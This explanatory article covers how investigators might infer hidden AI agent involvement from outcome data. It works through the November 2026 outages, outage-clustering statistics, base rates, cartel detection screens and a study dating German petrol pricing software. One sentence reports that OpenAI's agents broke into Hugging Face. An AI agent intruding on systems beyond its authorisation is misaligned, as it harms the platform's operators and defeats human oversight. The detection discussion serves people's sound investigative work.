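# Inferring hidden AI agent involvement from outcome data alone

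## What outcome data can and cannot show

Inferring hidden AI agent involvement from outcome data means working out, from results alone, whether an autonomous AI agent helped produce them. An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Outcome data are records of results, such as prices, bids, posts, dates and incident counts. Process records are evidence of how those results came about, such as action logs, source code, messages, account records and internal documents. Without full process records, which often show directly whether an agent was involved, an investigator has to infer the cause from patterns in the outcome data. Competition authorities faced this problem with human cartels long before AI agents existed, and financial regulators, social networks and security teams now face it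 too.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, much of the American public tried this kind of reasoning at once. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), listed the failures. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide on 11 November (most other accounts give the 12th). On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. On the 16th, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions, and United Airlines held departing flights. On the 17th, Apple's App Store, sign-ins at the hotel chain Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all had trouble.

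People suspected AI almost immediately. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) described an online frenzy about an "AI agent doomsday". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Mullin's source was an industry contact he would not name, who theorized that programs which write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also suspected AI. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Some of the alarm may have been automated, since *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech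 outages* (Sabin, 2026) reported that suspected bots of unknown origin drove nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts.

The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or caused by criminals. In the same interview, Mullin expressed 98% certainty that there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. Microsoft, United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott said they had no evidence of a link or an attack, and Microsoft added that its outage was not caused by "AI / agents". However, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported one intrusion that month, into an unclassified CIA system, citing an anonymous source.

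A finding of "no evidence" is about as reliable as the search behind it. Marcus told Lichtenberg that the companies were probably not being fully candid and had probably not finished investigating. That was a fair complaint on 17 November, but detailed accounts now exist for the two largest failures, Microsoft's from 15 November and the FAA's from 1 December, and neither includes an AI agent.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary incident report, which traced the outage to a July update for the servers that route traffic into Microsoft 365. Under heavy load, a defect in the update could exhaust a server's processor and memory. Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was milder. In November, Teams traffic switched to the gateway that also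 carried email, a day after an unrelated fault had disabled nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity. Each server that stopped responding pushed its traffic onto the next, and within two hours more than 80% of them were unresponsive.

The FAA gave a more ordinary explanation, a bad router installation. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. According to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, using a flawed fiber-optic line. This caused roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic.

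The parties still disagree about who was at fault. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". This dispute is better evidence against an AI agent's involvement than any single denial, because both companies had good reason to blame a third party and neither blamed an AI agent.

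All of this came from process records: change histories, test records, and the testimony of people who knew what the technicians had done. The public count of failures showed none of it. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about services that have stopped working, can measure how many people are complaining and when. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) points out that Downdetector's data cannot show what caused an outage.

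### How easily chance makes clusters

The count was what alarmed people, though, so it deserves a closer look. Suppose that major outages average one a week and that each happens independently of the rest. The rate is an assumption made for illustration. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, then gives the probability of exactly *k* outages in a week as e⁻¹/*k*!. Adding up the cases of zero, one, two and three outages gives

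e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.981,

so a given week has four or more with probability 1.9%. To somebody who has just lost email, a flight and a bank transfer in six days, that looks like proof of something. But a year has 52 weeks. The probability that every one of them stays below four is 0.981 to the power of 52, or about 37%, and so a year contains at least one such week with probability about 63%.

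Even that probability is too low, because people also notice clusters that span two calendar weeks. The November failures ran from a Wednesday or Thursday to the following Tuesday. If a similar cluster in any seven-day period, starting on any day, would have caused the same alarm, the yearly probability rises to roughly 90%.

The real rate seems close to the assumed one. Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that the site records a little more than one large outage a week, defined as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Giles thought the November week, which had four, looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Only two weeks in the past year had more than four.

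The simple model does not quite fit those two weeks. If outages are independent and average one a week, a week with five or more should occur about once in five years. At an average of 1.2 a week, it should occur about once in two and a half years. Two such weeks in a single year suggest that real outages cluster more than independent events would. One of the two was Christmas week, so perhaps the rate rises at certain times of year for many companies at once. A cluster can therefore be too large for pure chance and still have an ordinary common cause.

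Senator Mark Warner suggested that the November incidents had a common cause too: organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI tools now find faster than anyone can fix them. This is plausible but has little support. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine incidents between 12 and 17 November and found explicit reporting of patching work behind only one, the NSA's.

Hochstein counted nine and Downdetector four for the same week, but the choice of time window affects the result as much as the choice of list. Walker reported that Downdetector received nearly 6 million US complaints in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. The 30 days to the same date had three major outages, compared with a typical five. A reader could reasonably describe that November as having the worst week of the year or as a rather quiet month. People who choose the window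 after seeing the data will usually choose the one that makes the results look more alarming.

### People, fixed-rule software or autonomous agents

Some patterns survive this sort of scrutiny, but several kinds of cause could explain them. Suppose two rival shops sell the same product at a supracompetitive price, meaning a price above what independent competition would produce. Whenever one shop cuts its price, the other matches the cut the same day, and both soon return to the original price.

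When two shops both keep their prices high, their managers may have agreed to do so. They may also have got there without communicating, each keeping the price up because the other would respond to any cut, which economists call tacit collusion. Alternatively, software may be setting the prices. Both shops may use fixed-rule software, which follows rules a person wrote, such as "match the lowest rival price", and does not learn. Or each owner may have given an autonomous AI agent the job of raising profits, and the agents may have found by trial and error that price cuts do not raise them.

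An investigator who sees only the prices sees high prices, quick matching and no lasting undercutting in each case. Mixtures are also common. In El Dorado, a person decided to press on, and a router then followed its configuration about a thousand times every few seconds.

It helps to split the accusation "AI did this" into three claims, because each needs its own evidence.

The claim that **software acted** is the easiest to support from outcome data. People sleep, type slowly and take weekends off. A price that changes within two seconds of a rival's, at four in the morning, every night for a month, was not set by hand. Measurable features like these are called markers when they are used as signs of something nobody has observed directly. Economists used sudden changes in pricing behaviour as markers to identify which German petrol stations had probably adopted pricing software. But speed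 and regularity are as typical of a ten-line script as of an AI agent.

Whether an agent **acted autonomously** depends on who chose the steps. If a person reads and approves each price before it goes live, the prices may be identical to those of a system that runs alone. The direct evidence is in instructions, action logs and approval records. Outcomes can help only where an agent does something that no plausible written rule or human supervisor would have produced, and it is hard to say in advance what that would be.

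Whether the software **caused the harm** depends on what would have happened without it. Outcome data are often the best evidence for this, but they have to include a comparison, either with the same market before the software arrived or with similar markets that never got it. Finding the software in an expensive market is not enough, because sellers in expensive markets may be the most likely to buy it. The same problem arises even with the ground stop. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights and, as Hanson noted, cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

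The November failures show how far these claims can come apart. In Arkansas software acted and set off the harm, with no autonomy in the sense used here. The NSA's outage is stranger. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, in which AI had helped to find serious flaws. On that account AI was part of the chain of causes, yet what took the network down was a repair job, and nobody has reported an agent at work inside the agency. (The NSA itself spoke only of scheduled routine maintenance.)

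Much of the public argument that week confused these meanings. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, called AI the "chief suspect" while citing experts who thought most of the failures came from attempts to fix flaws that AI had identified. Those experts and Mullin's contact both blamed AI but were describing quite different events.

### What a flag is worth

Investigators usually start with thousands of markets or accounts and run a screen, a statistical test that picks out the cases worth investigating. Two numbers describe how well a screen works. Its power is the probability that it flags a case in which what investigators are looking for is present, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. How likely a flagged case is to be a real one also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are real, which doesn't depend on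 the quality of the test.

Suppose an authority screens 10,000 markets, and hidden AI agents are setting prices in 1% of them. The screen correctly flags 80% of the markets with hidden agents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Agents absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flags, 80 (14%) are correct. The screen flags a large share of the markets it should and only one in twenty innocent markets, but innocent markets outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so most of the flags are wrong.

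A quicker calculation gives the same result and works for any piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. For a flag from this screen, it is 0.80/0.05, or 16. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

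With the same screen, 64% of flags would be right at a base rate of 10%, but fewer than 2% would be right at a base rate of 0.1%. Nobody knows the base rate of hidden agents in most markets, so nobody can say how likely a given flag is to be right. An authority that wanted half its flags to be right at a base rate of 1% would need a likelihood ratio of 99, which at 80% power means a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

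A 14% chance is still useful because it is fourteen times the starting figure, and it leaves an authority with 575 leads to check instead of 10,000. It would be reckless to accuse anyone on that basis, but the purpose of a screen is to decide where to look for process records.

The authority could run a second screen on the flagged markets. If that screen were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, the odds that a market failing both was correctly flagged would be 256 to 99, a probability of 72%. Independence is hard to achieve, because two tests applied to the same prices tend to be wrong about the same markets. For example, a jump in wholesale costs can make innocent sellers raise prices together and so trip both tests.

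The likelihood ratio also limits how much evidence the November cluster could have provided. The assumption most favorable to the agent theory is that, if AI agents were breaking critical systems, every year would contain a week with four or more major outages. At the illustrative rate used earlier, chance alone produces such a week in 63% of years. The ratio is therefore at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, because no probability exceeds 1. Someone who gave the agent theory a 1% chance before that week should have raised it to a little under 2% based on the count. Only someone who had named that particular week beforehand could divide by 1.9%, the chance of four or more outages in a given week, and get a ratio above 50.

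All these calculations assume that the test's power and false-positive rate are known. Measuring them requires ground truth, meaning enough cases in which we know independently of the test whether an agent was involved. Such cases are scarce for hidden agents, almost by definition.

### When more data does not help

Tests fail to find things for two quite different reasons, and the remedy for one is useless against the other.

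Low statistical power is the problem that more data can fix. If AI agents raise a certain price on 55% of days and people raise it on 50%, with each day independent, the difference is easy to miss over 100 days. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect an agent only about a quarter of the time. With about 620 days of data, it would detect one 80% of the time, and with several thousand, almost always.

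If agents and people both raise the price on 50% of days and behave alike in every other recorded respect, a test that flags people 5% of the time also flags agents 5% of the time, whether it has 100 days of data or a million. Statisticians and economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two causes produce the same distribution of outcomes. Every possible record is then equally probable under either cause, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the investigator's initial odds don't change.

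In the ground stop, an AI agent that forced the same router onto the network, with the same configuration over the same flawed line, would have caused the same flood and grounded the same flights. No one could tell from cancellation counts whether an agent or the technician was responsible, even with ten more years of data.

Equivalence always concerns a particular set of records, so a different kind of record can sometimes resolve it. Daily closing prices, however many days they cover, cannot distinguish a manager who matches a rival's price by lunchtime from a program that matches it in two seconds, but prices stamped to the second can. Much of the ingenuity in this field goes into finding an outcome that the possible causes affect differently.

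The hardest pair to tell apart is fixed-rule software and an agent that has settled on the same rule. Both act quickly and at all hours, and finer timestamps don't help as long as the agent keeps to the rule. A change in conditions might separate them. Suppose a supplier's costs double, or a third seller opens nearby and undercuts everyone. A program told to match the lowest price will keep matching it, even at a loss, while an agent told to make money may well try something else. If prices departed from the old rule at that moment, that would be some evidence of an agent. But a person might have rewritten the rule that same week, and an investigator would have to check the program's change history to find out.

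## Statistical screens for human cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree on prices or on who will win each contract. Economists have searched price records for cartels, on and off, for more than fifty years, and many of the patterns they looked for are now treated as signs of pricing algorithms. The early results were poor. In the 1970s, a US Department of Justice unit investigated government auctions with identical bids and uncovered no conspiracies in six years. Later efforts were more successful. In South Africa, a screen gave the competition authority grounds to raid cement companies, after which cartel members applied for leniency and the case ended in convictions.

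Joseph Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* (2004) distinguishes three stages, all of which the South African case went through. Screening identifies markets that deserve a closer look. Verification tries to rule out competition as an explanation by accounting for costs, demand and anything else that moves prices. Prosecution has to persuade a court, and in the United States economic evidence alone is usually not enough. Prosecutors also need evidence that the firms coordinated, because tacit collusion can produce the same prices as an explicit agreement and is legal in most countries.

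### Harrington's collusive markers

Investigators can screen for markets where a cartel would be easy to run, with few firms, a uniform product and stable demand. Harrington (2006), in *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels*, expects this to flag mostly innocent markets, because very few markets contain a cartel even when conditions are ideal for one. Harrington prefers to look at patterns in prices and sales, and lists ten markers of collusion drawn from theory and from cartels that authorities had caught.

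| Marker | How a cartel might produce it |
|---|---|
| Higher list prices, with less variation between customers | Fewer prices are easier to agree on and to monitor |
| Steady price rises after a steep fall | Firms turn to collusion when prices collapse, then raise them gradually |
| Prices rise while imports fall | Members stay out of each other's home markets |
| Firms' prices move closely together | Members set prices or bids jointly |
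| Firms also match on extras, such as delivery charges | A member could otherwise cheat by giving the extras away |
| Low price variance | Members pass on cost changes slowly, partly to avoid alarming buyers |
| Abrupt switches between high and low prices | Members punish suspected cheating with a spell of low prices |
| Very stable market shares | Members freeze their shares at the level before the cartel |
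| Stable shares within a subgroup of firms | The same, where outsiders also sell |
| A firm's high share in one period tends to precede a low one | Members take turns |

Some of these markers contradict each other. A cartel that punishes cheats with price wars will not have low price variance, and one whose members take turns will not have stable shares. Harrington cites research on real cartels in which price variance was lower than usual for lysine, an animal feed additive, but higher for citric acid. An investigator who screens for a single marker will miss cartels that work in some other way. Harrington also warns that data which fit collusion may fit competition equally well.

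### Frozen perch and Louisville petrol

The standard example of low price variance is a cartel that sold frozen perch to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. Several defendants had been convicted of rigging bids, so here the ground truth was known. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, which a journal published in 2006, compared weekly prices before and after the cartel collapsed in 1988. Their measure was the coefficient of variation:

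CV = *s* / *x̄*

Here *x̄* is the average price over a period and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how far prices typically differ from that average. A successful cartel should lower the CV both by raising the average and by reducing the variation around it.

During the cartel the average price was $3.544 a pound with a standard deviation of $0.078, giving a CV of 0.022. Afterwards the average was $2.970 and the standard deviation $0.283, giving a CV of 0.095. The average fell by only 16%, but the CV more than quadrupled. The price of fresh perch, the main cost, also became more variable, but its CV rose by just 42%, too little to explain the change.

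Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the measure to a market where nobody knew whether sellers were colluding. They had daily prices from 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002, recorded whenever a driver paid with a company fuel card. They filled the many gaps in the data with statistical estimates. A local cartel should have appeared as a cluster of neighbouring stations with high average prices and an unusually low CV.

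They found no such cluster. The highest CV of any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the CV for perch changed fourfold. Some stations along one road had slightly higher and steadier prices than most, but an oil company that sets prices centrally for its own stations could also produce this pattern.

Nobody learned whether the stations were competing or the screen had missed a cartel. One fish cartel is also weak evidence of how steady a petrol cartel's prices should be. The four economists, one of whom ran the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, concluded that they were "uncertain whether screening for conspiracies is a good use of scarce enforcement resources".

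### Structural breaks in pasta prices

A variance screen works only if the cartel keeps prices steady. *A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion* (Crede 2015, published in a journal in 2019) makes the weaker assumption that any cartel must change how prices are set, because otherwise it would gain nothing from colluding. Its screen looks for a structural break, which is a lasting change in the statistical behaviour of a series, such as its average or its response to another series.

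The starting point is a regression that explains price changes under competition:

Δ*P*ₜ = α₁Δ*C*ₜ + α₂Δ*D*ₜ + α₃Δ*S*ₜ + εₜ

Δ*P*ₜ is the change in price in month *t*, and the terms on the right are changes in costs (*C*), demand (*D*) and market characteristics (*S*), plus an error. The coefficients α measure how strongly prices respond to each. The old pattern of competition still explains prices if the coefficients stay the same over time, but not if they shift or the errors become mostly positive or mostly negative.

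Crede tried this on monthly pasta prices from 2003 to 2012 in three countries. Italy had a cartel from October 2006 to March 2008, and Spain had one for about three months in 2007. France had none, but French pasta prices still rose by about 30% when durum wheat became expensive, which makes France a good test of whether the screen falsely flags a market that has no cartel. The regressions included the costs of wheat, labour, energy and borrowing, as well as household spending. Crede had no data on market characteristics and had to assume they were roughly stable.

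For each country, Crede ran three kinds of stability test, two of them with four different window lengths, giving nine results. At the usual 5% threshold, seven of the nine showed a break in Italy. In Spain seven did, and an eighth was exactly at the threshold. In France two did. Crede followed the majority, which gives the right answer for all three countries, but an analyst who had run only one of the two French tests that showed a break would have wrongly accused the industry of collusion. Including costs in the regression mattered even more than the choice of test. Without them, the tests showed a break in France that was due to expensive wheat.

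Dating the cartels was harder. The screen dated the first Italian break to June 2007, when the cartel's effect on prices first became visible, eight months after it formed. Crede points out that this was nine months before the Italian authority stepped in. However, the calculation used data up to 2012, and Crede had excluded the months from 2007 onwards when choosing the regression, partly because their prices looked suspicious. An official working in June 2007 would have had neither advantage. The Spanish cartel was too short to date reliably, and its estimated start moved between March and July 2007 depending on a technical setting.

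The screen also detected later breaks, which Crede interprets as tacit collusion starting in both countries and ending in Spain. That may be right, but the tests show only that pricing changed. They can't distinguish tacit from explicit collusion, or either from an unmeasured cause.

### Machine-learning screens for rigged bids

Auctions give investigators more data, because the losing bids are often public. In a typical rigged auction, the cartel chooses a winner and the other members submit cover bids, which are deliberately higher offers that make the auction look competitive. Cover bids tend to cluster far enough above the winning bid to avoid any risk of undercutting it. In one Swiss case, the gap between the two lowest bids was about six times the largest gap between any other neighbouring bids.

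Huber and Imhof (2019) trained algorithms to recognise such patterns in 584 Swiss tenders whose status was known from investigations. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022) reports that the algorithms correctly classified 84% of the tenders not used in training. The two most useful features were the CV, here calculated across the bids in one tender, and the gap between the lowest two bids relative to the other gaps between bids.

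All the bidders in those rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. When honest outsiders also bid, their offers blur the pattern and accuracy drops to between 61% and 77%. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, recovered some of the loss by calculating the features for every group of three or four bidders in a tender, because a group containing only cartel members still shows the pattern. When each rigged tender had five simulated honest bids added, this method raised accuracy from 76% to 86%. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, classified groups of firms instead of tenders and classified 90% correctly on Swiss, Japanese and Italian data.

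An authority that has never caught a cartel has no cases to train a screen on, so it would have to use one trained elsewhere, which lowers accuracy. The accuracy of a later method by Huber and Imhof fell from 95% within a country to 84% across countries. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, studied this on a larger scale by training on all but one of their markets and testing on the one left out. Across eight markets from Switzerland and Okinawa, Japan, an older machine-learning method averaged 76% accuracy, while their new network averaged 91%. The network links tenders that are close in time and share most of their bidders, so it can use evidence about one tender to classify another.

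With Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the network's average fell to 84%. Even these figures are somewhat flattering, because Imhof and colleagues tried more than thirty combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on the left-out markets. The average also hides a wide spread, as six of the eleven markets show:

| Market left out of training | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
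|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 15 of 68 (22%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Finland | 98 of 310 (32%) | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Sweden | 45 of 160 (28%) | 36 of 124 (29%) |
| Switzerland, market A | 3 of 302 (1%) | 92 of 490 (19%) |
| Switzerland, market D | 23 of 38 (61%) | 5 of 172 (3%) |
| Okinawa, smallest contracts | 53 of 143 (37%) | 11 of 220 (5%) |

Bid rigging shifts the features in the same direction almost everywhere, but the normal spread of bids differs between markets, even within one country. A spread that looks suspiciously tight in one market may be ordinary in another. In Finland, a flag raises the odds that a tender was rigged by a factor of only about 2.6. More than half of the tenders in the data were rigged, surely a far higher share than in most real markets, so the headline accuracy is a poor guide to how many flags would be right in practice.

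Harrington and Imhof suggest that a market probably deserves closer scrutiny if a screen flags 20% to 50% of its tenders. Finnish road building would have met that threshold even if only its competitive tenders were counted. In California, the network flagged only 1% to 6% of road contracts, and nobody has found a cartel in that market.

Some of the ground-truth labels are uncertain. The Okinawa tenders labeled "competitive" took place after a government investigation, but earlier research suggests that some firms kept rigging bids for smaller contracts. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore be actual collusion.

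A cartel can also pass some tests for competition and still be detected by others, as one in the Swiss canton of Ticino shows. From 1999 to 2005, nearly all the canton's road builders met every week under a written agreement. They tended to give each contract to the firm with the least work on its books or the shortest distance to travel, which probably also had the lowest costs. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) found in *Swimming in Dark Water* that the resulting bids followed costs so closely that they often passed standard tests for competition, although the cartel had raised prices by at least 45%. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber reached 86% on the same tenders using the spread of bids.

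### Why innocent markets get flagged

The simplest explanation for a low CV without collusion is stable costs. If the price of a seller's main input stays the same all year, the seller's own price will vary little even in a competitive market.

Shocks that hit all sellers produce the opposite pattern, in which their prices jump suddenly and together. The unusual petrol prices that the Federal Trade Commission looked into tended to be short-lived or to have an obvious explanation, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery outage. A merger or the exit of a competitor can also change how the remaining firms set prices, even if they never speak to each other.

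Price regulation can produce several of the same markers as a cartel at once. Suppose a government caps the price of bread below what bakers would otherwise charge. Every baker then charges the cap, so prices are identical and don't respond to the cost of flour. When the government lifts the cap, the data show a structural break. A cap above what sellers would otherwise charge can still act as a focal price, a number that stands out enough for sellers to settle on it without discussion. Round numbers and recommended retail prices can do the same. It is hard to tell, even by questioning the sellers, whether those who stay at a focal price are colluding tacitly or following habit.

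Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, argue that tests flag too many innocent markets when they assume that competing sellers calculate perfectly, because real sellers make mistakes and economists' models are never exact. They propose tests that allow for small errors and occasional large ones.

Verification can clear up many of these cases, as it did for France when the analysis included wheat prices. But it helps only with causes that someone has thought of and measured.

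### Screens that assume less about competition

Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, tried to avoid the problem by looking for bids that no competitive bidder would make, whatever its costs. They started from an odd pattern in thousands of government auctions, mostly for construction. Losing bids often exceeded the winning bid by about 2% of the maximum price the government would accept, but hardly any were closer.

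This is strange because a winner with no close rivals could have asked for more. Suppose a firm with cost *c* bids *b* and wins with probability *D*(*b*), so that its expected profit is (*b* − *c*) × *D*(*b*). If it is competing sensibly, raising the bid by 1% must not pay, which requires

*D*(1.01*b*) / *D*(*b*) ≤ (*b* − *c*) / (1.01*b* − *c*).

The right-hand side is largest when the cost is zero, where it equals 1/1.01, or about 0.99. So a 1% higher bid must cut a firm's chance of winning by at least about 1%, whatever its costs. For a firm with a more realistic 5% profit margin, the chance must fall by at least a sixth. An investigator can estimate the actual fall by counting how many winning bids would have lost had they been 1% higher. If almost none would have, the bids are inconsistent with competition at any level of costs. A cartel easily explains this pattern, since cover bids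 have to be clearly higher than the chosen winner's bid.

Stable costs and common shocks can't cause a false positive here, because the inequality holds for any cost. The test also allows for bidders knowing things the investigator doesn't, as long as their expectations are right on average. This answers much of the criticism of screens, but such a lenient test catches only blatant cases, and a cartel could pass it by placing one cover bid just above the winner's. The test still assumes that honest firms pursue their own profits, so a firm that reuses last year's bid out of laziness might fail.

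### What a flag says about AI

People alone produced every pattern described here. Ticino's contractors held votes, and the perch sellers steadied their prices in the 1980s without learning software. These screens compare collusion with competition, and their calculations don't depend on whether a person or a program chose the price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) cites Crede's screen in its study of German petrol stations, but a break in prices is as consistent with a new manager as with new software.

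## German petrol stations: dating pricing software from structural breaks

Assad and three other economists used structural breaks, which are also used to detect cartels, to look for pricing software. They wanted to know whether AI-driven pricing had raised German petrol prices, since trade publications suggested that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had a nearly complete record of petrol stations' prices but didn't know which stations used the software. They therefore inferred from the prices which stations had adopted it, then compared the profit margins of these inferred adopters with those of other stations.

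Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu described their paper on German petrol stations as the first empirical study of the effect of widespread algorithmic pricing on competition. They released several versions from 2020 onwards, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the final one in 2024.

### Public prices and secret software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the government's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, in practice within a minute. Apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. Historical files are also available, so a sceptic could rerun the break tests. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) cites a copy accessed in March 2026.

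Assad and colleagues used prices for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They subtracted taxes and the local wholesale price from each station's average daytime price to get its margin, which averaged 8.3 cents a litre on a price of about €1.36. They treated each postcode as a market. Of 5,781 postcodes, 2,094 had one station and 1,307 had two.

Petrol retailers rarely reveal how they set prices, and software suppliers rarely name their customers. Among the suppliers, a2i Systems, a Danish company, had published the most about its product. Its program collects data on prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to learn how they relate to results, sets a price and then repeats the process. Another supplier, Kalibrate, reported that 80–90% of station owners do not interfere with the default operation. At such a station, something close to an autonomous agent would be setting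 prices. But Assad and colleagues could not see whether a station used pricing software, or which product it used.

They looked for markers of the rapid, continuous reaction to the market that suppliers promised. In 2020 they used three: the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change, and the response time to a rival. They measured response time as the number of minutes a station took to change its price after a price change at the nearest station of another brand within a kilometre. They expected software to make changes more frequent and responses faster, while the size of changes could rise or fall.

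### The Quandt likelihood-ratio test

If an investigator knew the week in which a station installed software, a simple before-and-after comparison would do. For one station and one marker, the regression is

*y*ₜ = α + β*D*ₜ(τ) + γ*X*ₜ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the marker's value in week *t*. *D*ₜ(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, so β measures the jump. *X*ₜ is the price of crude oil, and εₜ is the error. For response time, Assad and colleagues also controlled for the number of price changes, because a station that changes its price more often will appear to respond sooner even if it ignores its rivals. An F-statistic measures how much including the jump improves the regression's fit, relative to the remaining noise.

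Nobody knew the week, so they used a method that the economist Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. The Quandt likelihood-ratio (QLR) test calculates the F-statistic for every candidate week and keeps the largest:

QLR = max *F*(τ)

The week with the largest value is the "best candidate" for the break. The test excludes the first and last 15% of weeks because an average over very few weeks is unreliable. About 110 candidate weeks remain, from mid-2016 to mid-2018.

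For a single week chosen in advance, an F-statistic above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level. The largest F-statistic from 110 weeks is much more likely to exceed 3.9 by chance, although the tests are not independent because neighbouring weeks give similar results. With the ordinary threshold, the test would find a break in more than a third of series that had none. Donald Andrews, an econometrician, derived the distribution of the maximum when there is no break. Using his critical values, Assad and colleagues required 8.68 for significance at 5% and 12.16 at 1%.

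These values do not correct for correlation between weeks. An ordinary F-statistic assumes that each week's error is independent of the last, but a station that is unusually active one week will probably be unusually active the next, and a run of such weeks resembles a lasting change. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring weeks' errors is 0.5 and fades as the weeks get further apart. The variance of a long average is then three times what the formula assumes, the F-statistic is about three times too large, and a test designed to find a false break 5% of the time finds one more than half the time. Analysts can correct for this, but the December 2020 appendix that describes the test mentions no correction.

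Changing variance causes a different error. The ordinary F-statistic pools the noise from before and after the candidate week. If prices are much more erratic near one end of the data, the test underestimates the uncertainty in the average of that short, noisy stretch. It then tends to find a break there, even when there is no real break or the real one is elsewhere.

The results suggest that the test rejected stability very easily.

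| Marker | Stations tested | Significant break at 5% | Average before and after | Share of breaks in spring and summer 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes a day | 13,022 | 12,919 (99%) | 6.2 → 9.1 | Almost 50% |
| Average size of change | 12,974 | 11,603 (89%) | 2.7 → 2.9 cents | Over 20% |
| Response time to a rival | 5,646 | 5,227 (93%) | 63 → 54 minutes | Almost 30% |

A test that finds a break in 99% of stations cannot by itself separate the ones that bought software from the ones that didn't, even if nearly every station in Germany did change its pricing at some point in those years. The changes are also modest, and a manager with a phone could respond to a rival within 54 minutes without software.

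Assad and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They labelled a station an adopter if the best-candidate weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. The December 2020 text is slightly unclear about whether those breaks also had to be significant. The definition mentions only best candidates, but the description of the adopters' break dates refers to markers with "a significant break". The breaks probably did have to be significant, but so many were that the difference is small.

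The test also allows for only one break per marker, although a station could have changed its habits several times in three years. The number of breaks an analyst finds can depend heavily on the method. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) applied several methods to one series, German oil import prices from 1960 to 1994. One found three breaks, another found nine, and a third, on its recommended settings, found at least 35. The methods roughly agreed on the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, so large, sudden changes are easier to date than much smaller ones, such as a station going from six price changes a day to nine.

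### How the estimates changed between versions

The study's definition of an adopter changed over time, and so did its results.

| Version | Markers | Window | Stations flagged | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 3 | 8 weeks | About 30% | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| December 2020 | 3 | 4 weeks | 3,323 (21%) | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
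| Published study | 4 | 4 weeks | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The introduction to the December version still gave the flagged share as 30%, although 3,323 is only 21% of the stations in the data.

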